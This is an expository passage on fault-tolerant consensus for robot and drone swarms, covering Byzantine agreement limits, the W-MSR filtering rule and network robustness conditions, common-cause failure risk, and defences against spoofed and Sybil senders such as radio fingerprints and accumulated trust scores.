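Safety alone doesn't ensure that a swarm does its job, since grounded drones never collide and a rule that ignores every message is immune to false ones. A useful guarantee therefore also includes a liveness property, such as reaching a decision within ten minutes, and specifies whether safety and liveness hold under the same corruption patterns.

Making a group safer can make it less likely to make progress. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) calculates this trade-off for PBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree even if some are Byzantine. If each computer fails independently with probability 1 percent, a group of four has a 99.94 percent chance of being safe and the same chance of making progress. Adding a fifth computer and requiring four votes for each step instead of three raises the chance of safety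 to 99.999 percent but lowers the chance of progress to 99.90 percent. The usual measure, the number of faults a group can tolerate, is exactly one for both groups, so it doesn't show this difference.

A swarm that stops to wait for more votes gives up progress for safety. This is sensible for floating robots in a harbor, but in the air stopping may be unsafe or impossible. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, and a hovering drone drains its battery. If a drone over a lake has ten minutes of charge left and needs four to reach the shore, it can hover safely for only six minutes, even though its position stays the same. The safe set must therefore be defined by battery charge as well as position, and contain only states from which the robot can still reach safety.

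After drones began to collide and fall in the Orlando drone show accident, the pilot had to choose whether to pause the show or let it continue. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, he considered the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of the airborne drones and their planned flight paths, and judged it safest to continue. The remaining drones finished and landed without further incident, though nobody can know whether pausing would have gone worse. A designer who plans to freeze the swarm whenever messages conflict has to decide before takeoff whether freezing is safer than continuing.

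### How likely the assumptions are to fail

A guarantee that tolerates three faults has no force once a fourth robot misbehaves. Suppose each of ten robots is faulty during a mission with probability 5 percent, independently of the others. The probability of more than three faults is

Σ_(k=4 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k) ≈ 0.00103

or about 0.1 percent, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* robots out of ten. Now add a 1 percent chance that a single cause, such as a counterfeit satellite signal, misleads all ten:

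0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00103 ≈ 0.0110

The chance of exceeding three faults in a single mission rises almost elevenfold, to about 1.1 percent. Over 100 missions, the chance of this happening at least once rises from about 10 percent to about 67 percent.

Tolerating more faults hardly helps against the shared cause:

| Faults tolerated | Risk of exceeding them, independent faults only | Risk with a 1% shared cause added |
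|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 1.01% |

Tolerating four faults instead of three reduces the independent part of the risk by a factor of 16 but the total risk by less than a tenth. If the guarantee is sound, these risk figures are upper limits on the probability of harm from excess faults, because a swarm built to tolerate three faulty robots may stay safe with four by chance.

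The 1 percent in this example is only an illustration. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe how engineers usually estimate such risks. In the beta-factor model they present, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives values of β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. If each robot's total failure probability is 5 percent, that range implies a risk of roughly 0.15 to 0.57 percent, still well above the result of treating all those failures as independent.

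Swarms may well need a higher β. Rausand and Lundteigen list the features that expose components to a shared cause of failure, including the same hardware, software, procedures, maintenance staff and environment, and a typical swarm has all of them. Frank and colleagues add that attacks often compromise a whole class of machines together. The remedy is to make the robots less alike, for example by giving half of them a barometer and half a laser altimeter, though identical robots are cheaper to build and maintain.

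No calculation covers causes that nobody has thought of. Prorok and colleagues use "robust" for systems that withstand disturbances within known limits and "resilient" for those that also overcome disturbances nobody modeled, often by reorganizing themselves. A recovery bound is useful for unmodeled disturbances because an engineer can check it against the log of a real flight without knowing what went wrong. But guaranteeing recovery in advance still requires stating which class of disturbances the guarantee covers.

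### Who chooses the safe set

A safety proof takes S as given, so it cannot correct an error by the manufacturer, operator or regulator who decides what S contains. In Orlando, the drones had a hard fence, a programmed boundary meant to keep them away from people. The NTSB reported that the 7-degree rotation of the show put this fence too close to the audience, and that someone had set it to 5 meters instead of the company's usual 1 meter. A proof that no drone would cross this fence would not have protected the spectators.

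*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) gives the most direct published guidance on what to specify. The first four of its ten questions cover ethics, legal compliance, whether engineers can analyze failures afterwards, and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behavior. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behavior and security, each once for individual robots and once for the swarm. Designers therefore have to look for harms that no single robot could cause. For example, warehouse robots that each move carefully might together block an exit.

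Hunt and Hauert try the checklist on an imagined swarm of 100 small floating robots, "bubblebots", that monitor pollution in a harbor and show their findings with colored lights. One bubblebot is too small to damage a boat, but 100 together might, so they call for safeguards against dense crowding. An engineer could define a safe set S by requiring that no circle five meters across ever contains more than ten robots. But their stop command sends all the robots to one area of the harbor for collection, which would violate that rule. Writing S down exactly exposes such conflicts. Here the designer would have to collect the robots in batches or make an exception to the rule.

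Hunt and Hauert warn that an attacker could place "fake pollutants" in the water. Their proposed signature for genuine swarm members would expose an intruder but not this attack, because the robots would be correctly reporting what they sense. A class A of corruption patterns that covers only false messages therefore leaves it out. The bubblebots also need more than validity, because they could do harm by missing real pollution or raising a false alarm, and both depend on whether the shared estimate is true.

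For pollutants that affect safety, Hunt and Hauert want either formal verification or thorough testing in simulation and reality, with an approval process that might resemble the one for medicines. They also want users involved in the design, which makes sense because harbor staff know better than programmers where many robots would get in the way. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) develop assurance further in AERoS, their process for emergent swarm behavior.

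The checklist does not require numbers. Its last question is whether malicious actors can subvert the swarm's behavior, and for almost any swarm the answer is yes, if there are enough of them. A designer can give a more useful answer by stating how many compromised robots the swarm can withstand, what those robots may do, how much they can change the swarm's behavior, and how likely it is that the actual number of compromised robots will be higher.

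## Reaching agreement when some robots send false values

The number of misbehaving robots a swarm can withstand depends heavily on whether those robots can send different values to different neighbors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) gives the exact limit for computers that can all contact each other directly. According to a note published alongside the paper, engineers had until then generally assumed that a group of three computers could tolerate one fault. That assumption fails if the faulty computer is Byzantine.

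### Why three robots are too few

Suppose drones A, B and C exchange altitudes, and A and B are honest. C sends 10 meters to A and 12 meters to B. B then tells A that it received 12. As far as A can tell, either C sent two different values, or C is honest and sent 10 to both, and B is misreporting what it received.

If C is honest, A has to record 10 for it, because otherwise B could make A ignore an honest drone. But A receives the same messages when C is faulty, so it must record 10 then too. By the same reasoning, B must record 12. The two honest drones now disagree about C, and any average they compute from their records will differ too. Pease and colleagues prove that no number of message rounds fixes this, because C can keep sending each drone whatever that drone would receive if the other were faulty.

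Larger groups face the same limit. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, argue that if nine robots could tolerate three Byzantine members, three robots could each simulate three of the nine and thereby tolerate one Byzantine member, which is impossible. A group of N robots can therefore tolerate F Byzantine members only if

N ≥ 3F + 1

Four drones are enough for F = 1, using two rounds of messages. Each drone first sends its own value to the others, then passes on what it received. An honest drone then has three reports of C's value, one directly from C and two relayed. It records the value that at least two of them share, or a fixed default if all three differ. If C is honest, at least two of the reports are correct. If C is Byzantine, the other three drones are honest and relay its values accurately, so they all have the same three reports and record the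 same value.

Tolerating F Byzantine robots takes F + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly as F increases. With the algorithm of Lamport and colleagues, a swarm of ten robots, up to three of them Byzantine, needs 3,609 messages to share one robot's value and about 36,000 to share all ten.

In most swarms, some messages also have to pass through intermediaries that could alter them. If 2F + 1 paths link two honest robots and no two paths share an intermediary, at most F paths contain a misbehaving robot, so the value that arrives along most paths is correct. With only 2F paths, a true and a false value could arrive equally often, which is why the required connectivity is 2F + 1. According to *On Connectivity and Robustness in Random Intersection Graphs* (2019), such algorithms often assume that every robot has a map of the entire network, which a moving swarm would have to keep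 updating.

Signatures remove the 3F + 1 limit. Once A and B have forwarded C's signed messages to each other, they hold the same two conflicting values and can apply the same rule, such as recording no value for C. Pease and colleagues show that this works for any number of faulty members. Lamport and colleagues show that it also works when some members are not in direct contact, as long as the honest members can reach each other through honest intermediaries.

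But the honest robots can then be sure only that their lists are identical. If six of ten robots sign false altitudes, the four honest ones will agree on a list with six false entries. According to the note on the 1980 paper, 2F + 1 computers are enough with signatures, presumably because a vote on the agreed list requires an honest majority.

### Approximate agreement

Drones rarely need exactly the same altitude, and a difference of a few centimeters is usually fine. In approximate agreement, the honest robots' final values only have to be close to each other and within the range of their starting values.

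Settling for approximate agreement does not reduce the number of robots required. Lamport and colleagues suppose that three generals, one of them a traitor, can agree on an attack time to within ten minutes. The commander could then send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between copies the other's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants cannot choose opposite actions because their times are at most ten minutes apart. The three generals would therefore have reached exact agreement, which is impossible when one is a traitor.

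Approximate agreement allows much simpler algorithms, in which the robots don't have to relay who sent what to whom. In the classic version, which LeBlanc and colleagues trace to work on networks where every member receives values from all the others, each member ignores the F largest and F smallest values it receives and averages some of the rest. If at most F values are false, any false value that remains lies between honest ones.

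### W-MSR step by step

LeBlanc and colleagues adapted this idea to networks in which robots hear only their neighbors. In their rule, Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced or W-MSR, every honest robot does the following in each round:

1. It collects its neighbors' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values strictly larger than its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest among the values strictly smaller than its own.
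3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

A robot always keeps its own value, even when that value is the most extreme on the list. The older rule could discard it, although it is the only value the robot knows has not been falsified.

Take the four drones again, with honest values of 10, 11 and 12 meters, a constant false report of 100, equal weights and F = 1:

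| Honest drone at | Receives | Drops | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11, 12, 100 | 100 | 10, 11, 12 | 11 |
| 11 | 10, 12, 100 | 10, 100 | 11, 12 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 10, 11, 100 | 10, 100 | 11, 12 | 11.5 |

In the next round, the lowest drone climbs to about 11.33 meters and the other two stay at 11.5. The gap between them shrinks by two thirds each round, and all three settle at 11.5. Under plain averaging, the same drones were at 33.25 meters after one round and still climbing.

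The false 100 never enters an average, so a report of 1,000 would have given the same result. But the drones don't quite recover their original average of 11, because two of them also drop the genuine 10. They cannot know that all the false values are at the top.

### Why honest values stay in their starting range

The drones' safety does not depend on these particular numbers. Let M be the largest value that any honest robot holds in some round. Any neighbor that sends an honest robot *i* a value above M must be misbehaving, since no honest robot holds such a value. At most F of *i*'s neighbors misbehave, so *i* receives at most F values above M. These are larger than its own value and anything an honest neighbor sent, so they are at the top of its list and it drops them all.

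By the same argument, *i* discards every value below the smallest honest value, m. The values *i* averages therefore all lie between m and M, and so does their average. The range of honest values can shrink from one round to the next but never widen.

LeBlanc and colleagues prove this for every network, however sparse, and for both Byzantine and malicious robots, assuming only the bound F. (Others have since used a computer to check a proof of the wider consensus result.) But a robot that discarded every value it received would also stay in range, so the harder part is ensuring that the honest robots also agree.

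### A well-connected network that gets stuck

Suppose six drones fly in two groups of three. Each drone receives messages from the other two in its group and from one partner in the other group, so the network forms a triangular prism. The network's connectivity is three, which is the 2F + 1 required when F = 1.

All six drones are honest. One group starts at 10 meters and the other at 12. A drone at 10 receives 10, 10 and 12, drops the 12 and stays where it is. A drone at 12 likewise drops the 10 and stays, so the two groups never agree. This is a small case of a construction by LeBlanc and colleagues, who illustrate it with eight robots, F = 2 and a connectivity of five.

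The prism has enough separate paths, but W-MSR does not use them. Each robot judges only the values it receives directly, and a lone honest report from the other group looks like a false one. W-MSR therefore needs at least some robots to have several direct links to the other group.

LeBlanc and colleagues turn this requirement into a property called (r,s)-robustness. For a group of robots S, let X(S) be the set of members that have at least *r* neighbors outside S. A network is (r,s)-robust if, for every two nonempty groups S₁ and S₂ with no members in common, at least one of these statements is true:

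- |X(S₁)| = |S₁|, so every member of S₁ has at least *r* neighbors outside S₁
- |X(S₂)| = |S₂|, so every member of S₂ has at least *r* neighbors outside S₂
- |X(S₁)| + |X(S₂)| ≥ s, so the two groups together contain at least *s* such robots

An (r,1)-robust network is called *r*-robust for short.

The prism is not (2,2)-robust. If S₁ and S₂ are the two groups of three, no drone has two neighbors outside its group, so X(S₁) and X(S₂) are both empty and all three statements are false.

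Three more links fix this by giving each drone a second partner in the other group. Every drone then hears four of the other five, so each member of any group of up to three has at least two neighbors outside it. If two groups of the six drones have no members in common, at least one group has three or fewer members, so the first or second statement is always true. With the same starting altitudes, a drone at 10 meters now receives two reports of 12 meters, drops one and climbs in response to the other.

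### The consensus theorem

LeBlanc and colleagues' main theorem covers a fixed network with at most F malicious robots in the whole swarm. Honest robots running W-MSR with parameter F reach consensus on a value within the range of their starting values, whatever those values are, if and only if the network is (F+1,F+1)-robust.

To see why robustness is necessary, suppose some pair of groups fails all three statements. Then at most F robots in the two groups have F + 1 or more neighbors outside their own group, and an attacker could control exactly those robots. Each group still contains an honest robot, and every honest robot in the two groups has at most F neighbors outside its own group. If one group starts at the lowest value and the other at the highest, and the malicious robots never change their values, each of these honest robots drops every value from outside its group and never changes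 its own.

The proof that robustness is sufficient starts from the assumption that the honest robots never agree. Their highest and lowest values then approach two different limits. One group of robots has values near the upper limit, and another has values near the lower one. Robustness ensures that some honest robot in these groups has at least F + 1 neighbors outside its own group. It drops at most F of their values, so it keeps at least one, which moves its own value away from its group's limit. Repeating the argument eventually leaves one of the groups without honest robots, which contradicts the assumption that honest values approach both limits.

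Other limits on misbehavior require different conditions:

| Misbehaving robots | Condition on the network | For F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At most F malicious robots in the swarm | (F+1,F+1)-robust: necessary and sufficient | (2,2)-robust |
| At most F malicious neighbors per honest robot | (2F+1)-robust: sufficient; (F+1)-robust: necessary | 3-robust is enough |
| At most F Byzantine robots, in the swarm or among each honest robot's neighbors | The honest robots' own network is (F+1)-robust: necessary and sufficient | Honest network is 2-robust |

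A designer can't know in advance which robots will be honest, but a (2F+1)-robust network satisfies the Byzantine condition whichever ones misbehave.

Three drones that all hear each other form a (2,2)-robust network, so W-MSR can tolerate one malicious drone. Suppose A is at 10 meters, B is at 12 and C broadcasts 100. A drops the 100 and moves toward B, while B drops both values and stays at 12, so they agree in the end. If C can instead send 10 to A and 12 to B, A drops B's value, B drops A's, and they stay two meters apart forever. In larger swarms where every robot hears every other, the conditions in the table require at least 2F + 1 robots if the misbehaving ones must send everyone the same value, and 3F + 1 if they can send different values. The second number is the limit that Pease and colleagues found.

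The theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit. It gives no bound on how long the robots will take to come within a given distance of each other, so a designer who needs a decision within ten minutes has to establish that bound separately.

### False values inside the honest range

W-MSR removes values outside the honest range, but a misbehaving drone can also report a value within it. If the fourth drone reports 12 meters in every round, the drone at 12 keeps that value at first because it isn't strictly larger than its own. After the first round, the honest drones are at 11, 11.5 and 11.67 meters, and they settle at about 11.58. If the fourth drone instead copies the highest honest drone's value in every round, it can raise the final value to 11.6.

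The honest drones' original average was 11. The absurd report of 100 left them at 11.5, and the plausible report of 12 left them further from 11. If the designer had promised a deviation of at most half a meter, the error would just stay within that limit with the report of 100 but exceed it with the report of 12.

In sparser networks, the bias can be much larger. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 robots in a (2,2)-robust network, with starting values between 0 and 1, and made the robot with the most neighbors malicious. Under plain averaging, it drove the others' values out of the starting range and prevented consensus. Under W-MSR, the others stayed in range and agreed, but the malicious robot could still bring them to any value between 0 and 1 by holding its own value constant there.

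No filter can completely prevent this kind of bias, because a robot that misreports its starting value and then follows the rule sends exactly what an honest robot with that starting value would send. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) has robots detect misbehavior and recover from it instead of trimming extreme values. The condition for one of its algorithms implies that every robot has at least 2F + 1 neighbors, so this approach still needs redundancy. Detection also requires a visible violation of the rule, which a false starting value alone doesn't provide.

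### Agreeing on several numbers at once

Drones often need to agree on a position or velocity rather than a single altitude. Researchers have extended W-MSR to these cases by running it separately on each coordinate, according to *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025). Each coordinate then stays within the range of the honest drones' values, but the combined result can still make no sense.

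Suppose three honest robots each propose what fractions of a swarm to send to three sites. Their proposals are (1,0,0), which sends every robot to site one, (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each coordinate therefore has the values 1, 0 and 0. Dropping the largest and smallest leaves 0, so the result is (0,0,0), which sends no robots to any site. Each coordinate is within the range of the proposed values, but (0,0,0) lies outside the proposals' convex hull because the coordinates of any weighted average of the proposals add up to 1.

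A centerpoint avoids this problem. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, a centerpoint always exists, and any flat boundary through it has at least n/(d+1) of the points on each side, counting points on the boundary toward both sides. If the centerpoint lay outside the convex hull of the honest points, some boundary through it would have only false points on one side. This is impossible when fewer than n/(d+1) of the points are false, so the centerpoint must then lie inside the hull. *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoints* (2020) builds an agreement rule on this idea.

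Under the limit given earlier for staying inside the hull, four drones can agree on an altitude when F = 1, but they need a fifth to agree on a point in three-dimensional space.

Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2025), in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus With Constraints*, consider robots that must also respect individual limits, such as the area each may enter. Each honest robot uses local information to combine the points it receives in a way that isolates the influence of Byzantine robots. An earlier version, *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (2022), explains that this update is equivalent to ordinary averaging on a network with the Byzantine robots and some links between honest robots removed.

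Losing those links can matter more when robots have constraints. In one example from the earlier version, one of four robots can receive information from two of the others, but its constraint prevents it from moving toward the group. The robots fail to agree even though none is Byzantine. A network with enough links for ordinary agreement may therefore have too few when each robot also has its own safe area.

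### How dense the network has to be

A common objection to W-MSR is that robustness requires dense networks. Every robot in an (F+1,F+1)-robust network needs at least 2F neighbors. Lee and Panagou (2025) warn in *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* that the required structures may be hard to maintain in practice.

The number of neighbors each robot needs does not have to grow with the swarm, however. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (r,s)-robust network stays so as robots are added, if each new robot receives values from at least r + s − 1 existing ones. To tolerate three malicious robots, a designer can start with seven that all hear each other and have each new robot listen to any seven already in the network.

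The more serious difficulty is that those seven neighbors have to be within radio range. Robots in the tile-floor simulations described earlier had 2.4 others in range on average, while this construction needs three per new robot even for F = 1. Robots can also relay values from further away, as in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), which reduces the connectivity they need. But an intermediary can alter what it relays, so the robots have to take account of the paths that values travel along, which makes W-MSR more complicated.

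Checking whether an existing network is robust is also hard. The definition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups, and 14 robots have about 2.4 million such pairs, while 100 robots have about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. A moving swarm would also have to repeat the check whenever its links changed.

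### Resilient flocking

Designers can avoid the full check by using a lower bound on robustness that is easier to compute. Saulnier and colleagues describe earlier work in which mobile robots used such a bound to agree on a flocking direction despite malicious members.

One bound of this kind uses algebraic connectivity (λ₂), which a computer can quickly calculate from a list of the network's two-way links. For any group S of at most half the robots, at least λ₂|S|/2 links lead out of it, so some member must have at least λ₂/2 neighbors outside the group. Of any two non-overlapping groups, at least one contains no more than half the robots, so the network is *r*-robust for *r* equal to λ₂/2 rounded up. Keeping λ₂ above 4 therefore guarantees 3-robustness, which is enough to tolerate one malicious neighbor per honest robot.

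For four drones that all hear each other, λ₂ is 4 and the bound correctly gives 2-robustness. But for the ring of 100 robots in which each hears the five nearest on either side, λ₂ is only about 0.22, so the bound guarantees no more than 1-robustness, although the ring is at least 3-robust. Designing a flock to satisfy this bound would therefore add many unnecessary links. Saulnier and colleagues similarly object that the networks in the earlier flocking work are often too highly connected for robots that have to spread out.

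Headings also need care because they are angles. Two drones with headings of 350 and 10 degrees are both flying almost due north, but the average of those numbers is 180, which is due south. W-MSR would treat 180 as within the honest range. The flock can avoid this by measuring headings from a shared reference direction, as long as all the honest headings lie well within the half circle centered on it.

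### Voronoi networks

Saulnier and colleagues propose a network that many robot teams already use, the communication graph of a Voronoi partition. The partition assigns every point in an area to the nearest robot, and the graph links robots whose regions share a border. Saulnier and colleagues prove that this graph is always (2,2)-robust for more than two robots, so the team can tolerate one malicious robot without checking anything. If there are more than four robots, also linking each robot to its neighbors' neighbors makes the network (3,3)-robust. It then tolerates two malicious robots in the team, or one among the neighbors of each honest robot.

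The basic network is sparse. Because its links don't cross, 100 robots have at most 294 of them, compared with 4,950 if every robot heard every other. The version with extra links can be much denser, and it can link every robot to every other when the robots are arranged in a circle. Saulnier and colleagues found evidence in small simulated networks that adding more distant neighbors keeps increasing robustness, but they did not prove it.

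Two conditions may be hard to meet in the field. Robots on the outer edge of a formation can share a border while being far apart, so some required links may exceed radio range. And if robots identify their neighbors from the positions they report to each other, a false position could change the network on which the guarantee depends.

### What happens if F is wrong

Saulnier and colleagues also broke the theorem's assumption by setting F to one in a simulation of 100 robots, two of which were malicious and shared values outside the safe range. On the basic Voronoi network, the honest robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both malicious robots as neighbors. On the denser network, they converged toward the value of one of the malicious robots. The extra links gave the malicious robots more influence, although they would have protected the honest robots if F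 had been set to two.

*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (2019) shows that malicious robots can bring every honest robot to any value the attackers choose if their number exceeds the bound, they all send the same constant, and they have enough redundant links to the others. The honest robots' distance from that value shrinks exponentially, so they again behave like the drones that use plain averaging.

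Choosing a very large F can prevent consensus, because each robot may then drop the values from up to 2F neighbors. In a basic Voronoi network, robots have fewer than six neighbors on average, so with F = 3 many of them could drop everything they receive. The six drones in the prism failed to reach consensus with F = 1 even though none of them misbehaved, and they would have reached it with F = 0.

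In *Trusted-Region Subsequence Reduction for Designing Resilient Consensus Algorithms*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2021) rely on trusted robots because F may be impossible to estimate. The designer no longer has to guess how many robots will misbehave, but must be sure that specific ones won't. That is probably easier for a few robots with better hardware than for a whole swarm, although an attacker then knows which robots to target.

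F also affects how an operator can steer the swarm. A single leader can steer a plain averaging swarm, but W-MSR filters out a lone leader just as it does a lone malicious robot. Usevitch and Panagou (2018) prove in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* that steering the swarm to an arbitrary value takes at least F + 1 leaders. If there were only F leaders and the followers all held another value, the followers would discard the leaders' reports.

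Even F + 1 leaders in an (F+1,F+1)-robust network may not be enough, since there may be no follower that hears all of them. Usevitch and Panagou therefore use a stronger condition that requires every group of followers to contain at least one member with 2F + 1 or more neighbors outside the group, counting both leaders and other followers. Their proof covers up to F misbehaving neighbors per follower, even if some leaders misbehave.

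### Robots that move in and out of contact

The main theorem assumes a fixed network, but LeBlanc and colleagues extend it to changing ones. If at most F robots in the swarm are malicious, the network has to be (F+1,F+1)-robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds, such as ten. It can have any number of missing links in the other rounds, because W-MSR keeps the honest values in range in any network. In another simulation with the 14 robots, they removed about half the links in nine of every ten rounds, and the honest robots still agreed, but more slowly.

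In *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning*, Wehbe and Williams (2022) design a team of robots that spread out to measure an unknown environment and meet occasionally to share what they have learned. The robots use a map of radio conditions, available before the mission starts, to choose meeting places where their network is most likely to be (r,s)-robust. The calculation assumes that links fail independently, but a hill or a jammer would probably block many links together, so the true probability could be quite different.

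W-MSR can only compare values that describe the same thing. If every robot measures a different place, an unusual reading may be false, or the place itself may be unusual. Wehbe and Williams therefore have the robots agree on two numbers that describe the whole environment: how strongly the measured quantity varies, and over what distance readings remain similar. Honest robots can then filter out false versions of these numbers, but this does not correct a false reading from a place that only one robot has visited.

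For some swarms, even occasional robustness is unrealistic. A network of 100 robots fails the test for F = 1 if a single robot at the edge has only one neighbor, even if the other 99 are well connected. Lee and Panagou mention an earlier study of this "non-resiliency" that examines how many robots may fail to agree with anyone else when a network isn't robust enough. Its results apply only to specific classes of networks.

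An honest robot that gets stuck can also cause trouble for others. It keeps sending a constant value, so its neighbors receive the same messages as they would from a malicious robot, and it uses up part of their allowance F. Lee and Panagou deal with this by letting poorly connected robots sit out. Their method is for swarms that follow leaders, and each update begins with a separate exchange of yes-or-no messages:

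1. Leaders mark themselves as active.
2. A follower becomes active once at least 2F + 1 of its neighbors report that they are active. The robots repeat this step as many times as there are followers.
3. Active followers share their values and apply W-MSR. The others keep their current value and send nothing.

Lee and Panagou prove that every honest follower stays within the range of honest values, which includes the leaders' value once that value is constant. A follower that is active infinitely often converges to the leaders' value, even if other followers never do. Misbehaving robots can influence which followers take part by sending false activity reports, but they can't push an honest follower out of the range as long as the bound F holds.

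If no robot misbehaves, the same yes-or-no exchange is also a fast, exact test of Usevitch and Panagou's condition for leaders, because the network satisfies that condition exactly when every follower ends up active. However, the exchange delays each W-MSR update. With 50 followers, the robots must first exchange activity messages 50 times, and the method assumes that they do so in step while the network stays the same. In a fast-moving swarm, the network may change before they finish. A follower that never becomes active also keeps its old value, so if the leaders are directing the swarm away from danger, the poorly connected robots at its edge could be left behind.

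## Telling real senders from spoofed ones

W-MSR kept the four drones in their safe band because only one sender was false and each drone dropped one extreme value on each side. Suppose the fourth drone now transmits under two names, and both report 100 meters. The honest drones still use F = 1, so each drops one report of 100 and includes the other in its average. After one round they are at 33.25, 41 and 41 meters.

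Setting F = 2 would stop this attack, but the attacker could then add a third name just by changing the sender address in a Wi-Fi packet. Any rule that counts votes or discards a fixed number of values has this weakness in a Sybil attack.

Forged robots can also make a network look better connected than it is. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) gives an example with 12 real robots and two forged ones. The network of 14 appears to be (2,2)-robust, so W-MSR should tolerate one malicious robot. Without the forged robots and their links, the network isn't (2,2)-robust and tolerates none. In a simulation, the 12 real robots used W-MSR to agree on a target's position. They rejected one forged robot's value but drifted toward the other's.

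A trusted authority could prevent one machine from posing as several by giving each machine exactly one cryptographic key. That is feasible if the swarm's membership is fixed before the mission. If robots join and leave, someone has to vet each newcomer, distribute its public key and cancel the keys of lost robots, perhaps while part of the swarm is out of contact.

### Radio fingerprints

*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses the radio signal itself, rather than keys, to detect spoofing. A signal usually reaches the receiver along several paths, one direct and others reflected off walls or objects. The directions and strengths of these paths form a fingerprint that depends on where the transmitter is. Messages sent under two names from the same transmitter therefore have nearly the same fingerprint, whatever they contain.

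Measuring a signal's direction normally takes an antenna array too bulky for a small drone. Gil and colleagues' receiver has two ordinary Wi-Fi antennas and spins in place, which lets it combine measurements from many positions as if it had a large array. An attacker might vary its transmission power to make its names look like different senders. The receiver guards against this by using the ratio of the signals at its two antennas, which stays the same when the power changes.

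The receiver then computes a confidence value for each name *i*:

α_i = β_i × Π_(j≠i) (1 − γ_ij)

Here β_i is the likelihood that the signal comes from the direction of *i*'s reported position, and γ_ij is the likelihood that *i* and *j* share a fingerprint. The confidence falls toward 0 if the reported position is false or if any other name has the same fingerprint. Forging more names creates more matches, which makes each forged name easier to detect.

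In the experiments, two AscTec quadrotors acted as receivers and ten iRobot Creates, small wheeled robots, as their clients. One client posed as several others. Gil and colleagues flagged every name with a confidence below 0.5 and compared the results with a simpler method that uses only signal strength:

| Attacker | Forged names detected | Real robots wrongly flagged | Signal strength only: detected | Signal strength only: wrongly flagged |
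|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

These tests were in a room with walls and obstacles, whose reflections help the method. Gil and colleagues also tested it in a chamber that absorbs reflections. There, a real robot also looked forged if it was within about 3 degrees of an attacker, as seen from the receiver. That is a gap of about 60 centimeters at the chamber's range of 12 meters. At 100 meters it would be more than 5 meters, and drones in open sky have few walls around them, so the indoor detection rates may be optimistic for an outdoor swarm.

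The method also limits how far an attacker can disrupt a coverage task, in which the quadrotors move to where they can best serve the ground robots. A cluster of forged robots would normally draw them away. If the quadrotors weight each client by its confidence value, the theorem bounds the expected distance between their final positions and the attack-free ones by

ε = b × D

where D is the size of the area. The factor *b* is the larger of two limits, one on the average weight that a forged client keeps and one on the average weight that a real client loses. For example, with *b* = 0.02 in a 10-meter room, the expected error is at most 20 centimeters. Over 12 runs in a room of 8 by 10 meters, unprotected quadrotors ended up 3.77 meters from their ideal positions on average, compared with two or three centimeters for protected ones.

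The guarantee assumes that each attacker has a single antenna and that the receivers are honest. An attacker who puts five radios in five places has five genuine fingerprints. The method can't prevent that, but it does force an attacker to add a radio for each new name.

### Adding up trust scores

One comparison of fingerprints can be wrong, especially over a noisy channel. Yemini and colleagues, whose trust scores appeared earlier, therefore let evidence accumulate. If α_ij(k) is the score that robot *i* gives neighbor *j*'s transmission in round *k*, the running total is

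B_ij(t) = Σ_(k=0 to t) (α_ij(k) − 1/2)

Robot *i* trusts *j* in round *t* if the total is at least 0. Scores above 1/2 raise the total and scores below 1/2 lower it, so random errors tend to cancel while a consistent difference adds up.

If a neighbor's average score is a distance *d* from 1/2, on the correct side, the probability of misclassifying it after *n* independent scores is at most

e^(−2nd²)

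If real senders average 0.6 and false ones 0.4, then *d* = 0.1. After 100 observations the bound is e^(−2), or about 13.5 percent. After 500 it is e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent.

That figure is for one robot judging one neighbor at one moment. A swarm needs every robot to judge every neighbor correctly and to keep doing so. For 15 honest and 30 malicious robots, the error bounds summed over all pairs and all later rounds still exceed 100 percent after 500 observations, so they guarantee nothing. Bringing the total down to 1 percent takes about 750 observations, or 75 seconds at ten rounds a second.

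Errors may be much rarer in practice than in this worst case. Yemini and colleagues simulated a swarm of that size in which the average scores were only 0.55 and 0.45. After 150 observations, the error bound for a single neighbor is still 47 percent. But the simulated scores always stayed within 0.3 of their average, and a normal approximation puts the actual error at roughly 0.02 percent. When the robots waited 150 rounds before averaging, the malicious robots had a negligible effect on the result, even though they outnumbered the honest ones two to one and all reported the most extreme value allowed.

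### Why a malicious majority is possible

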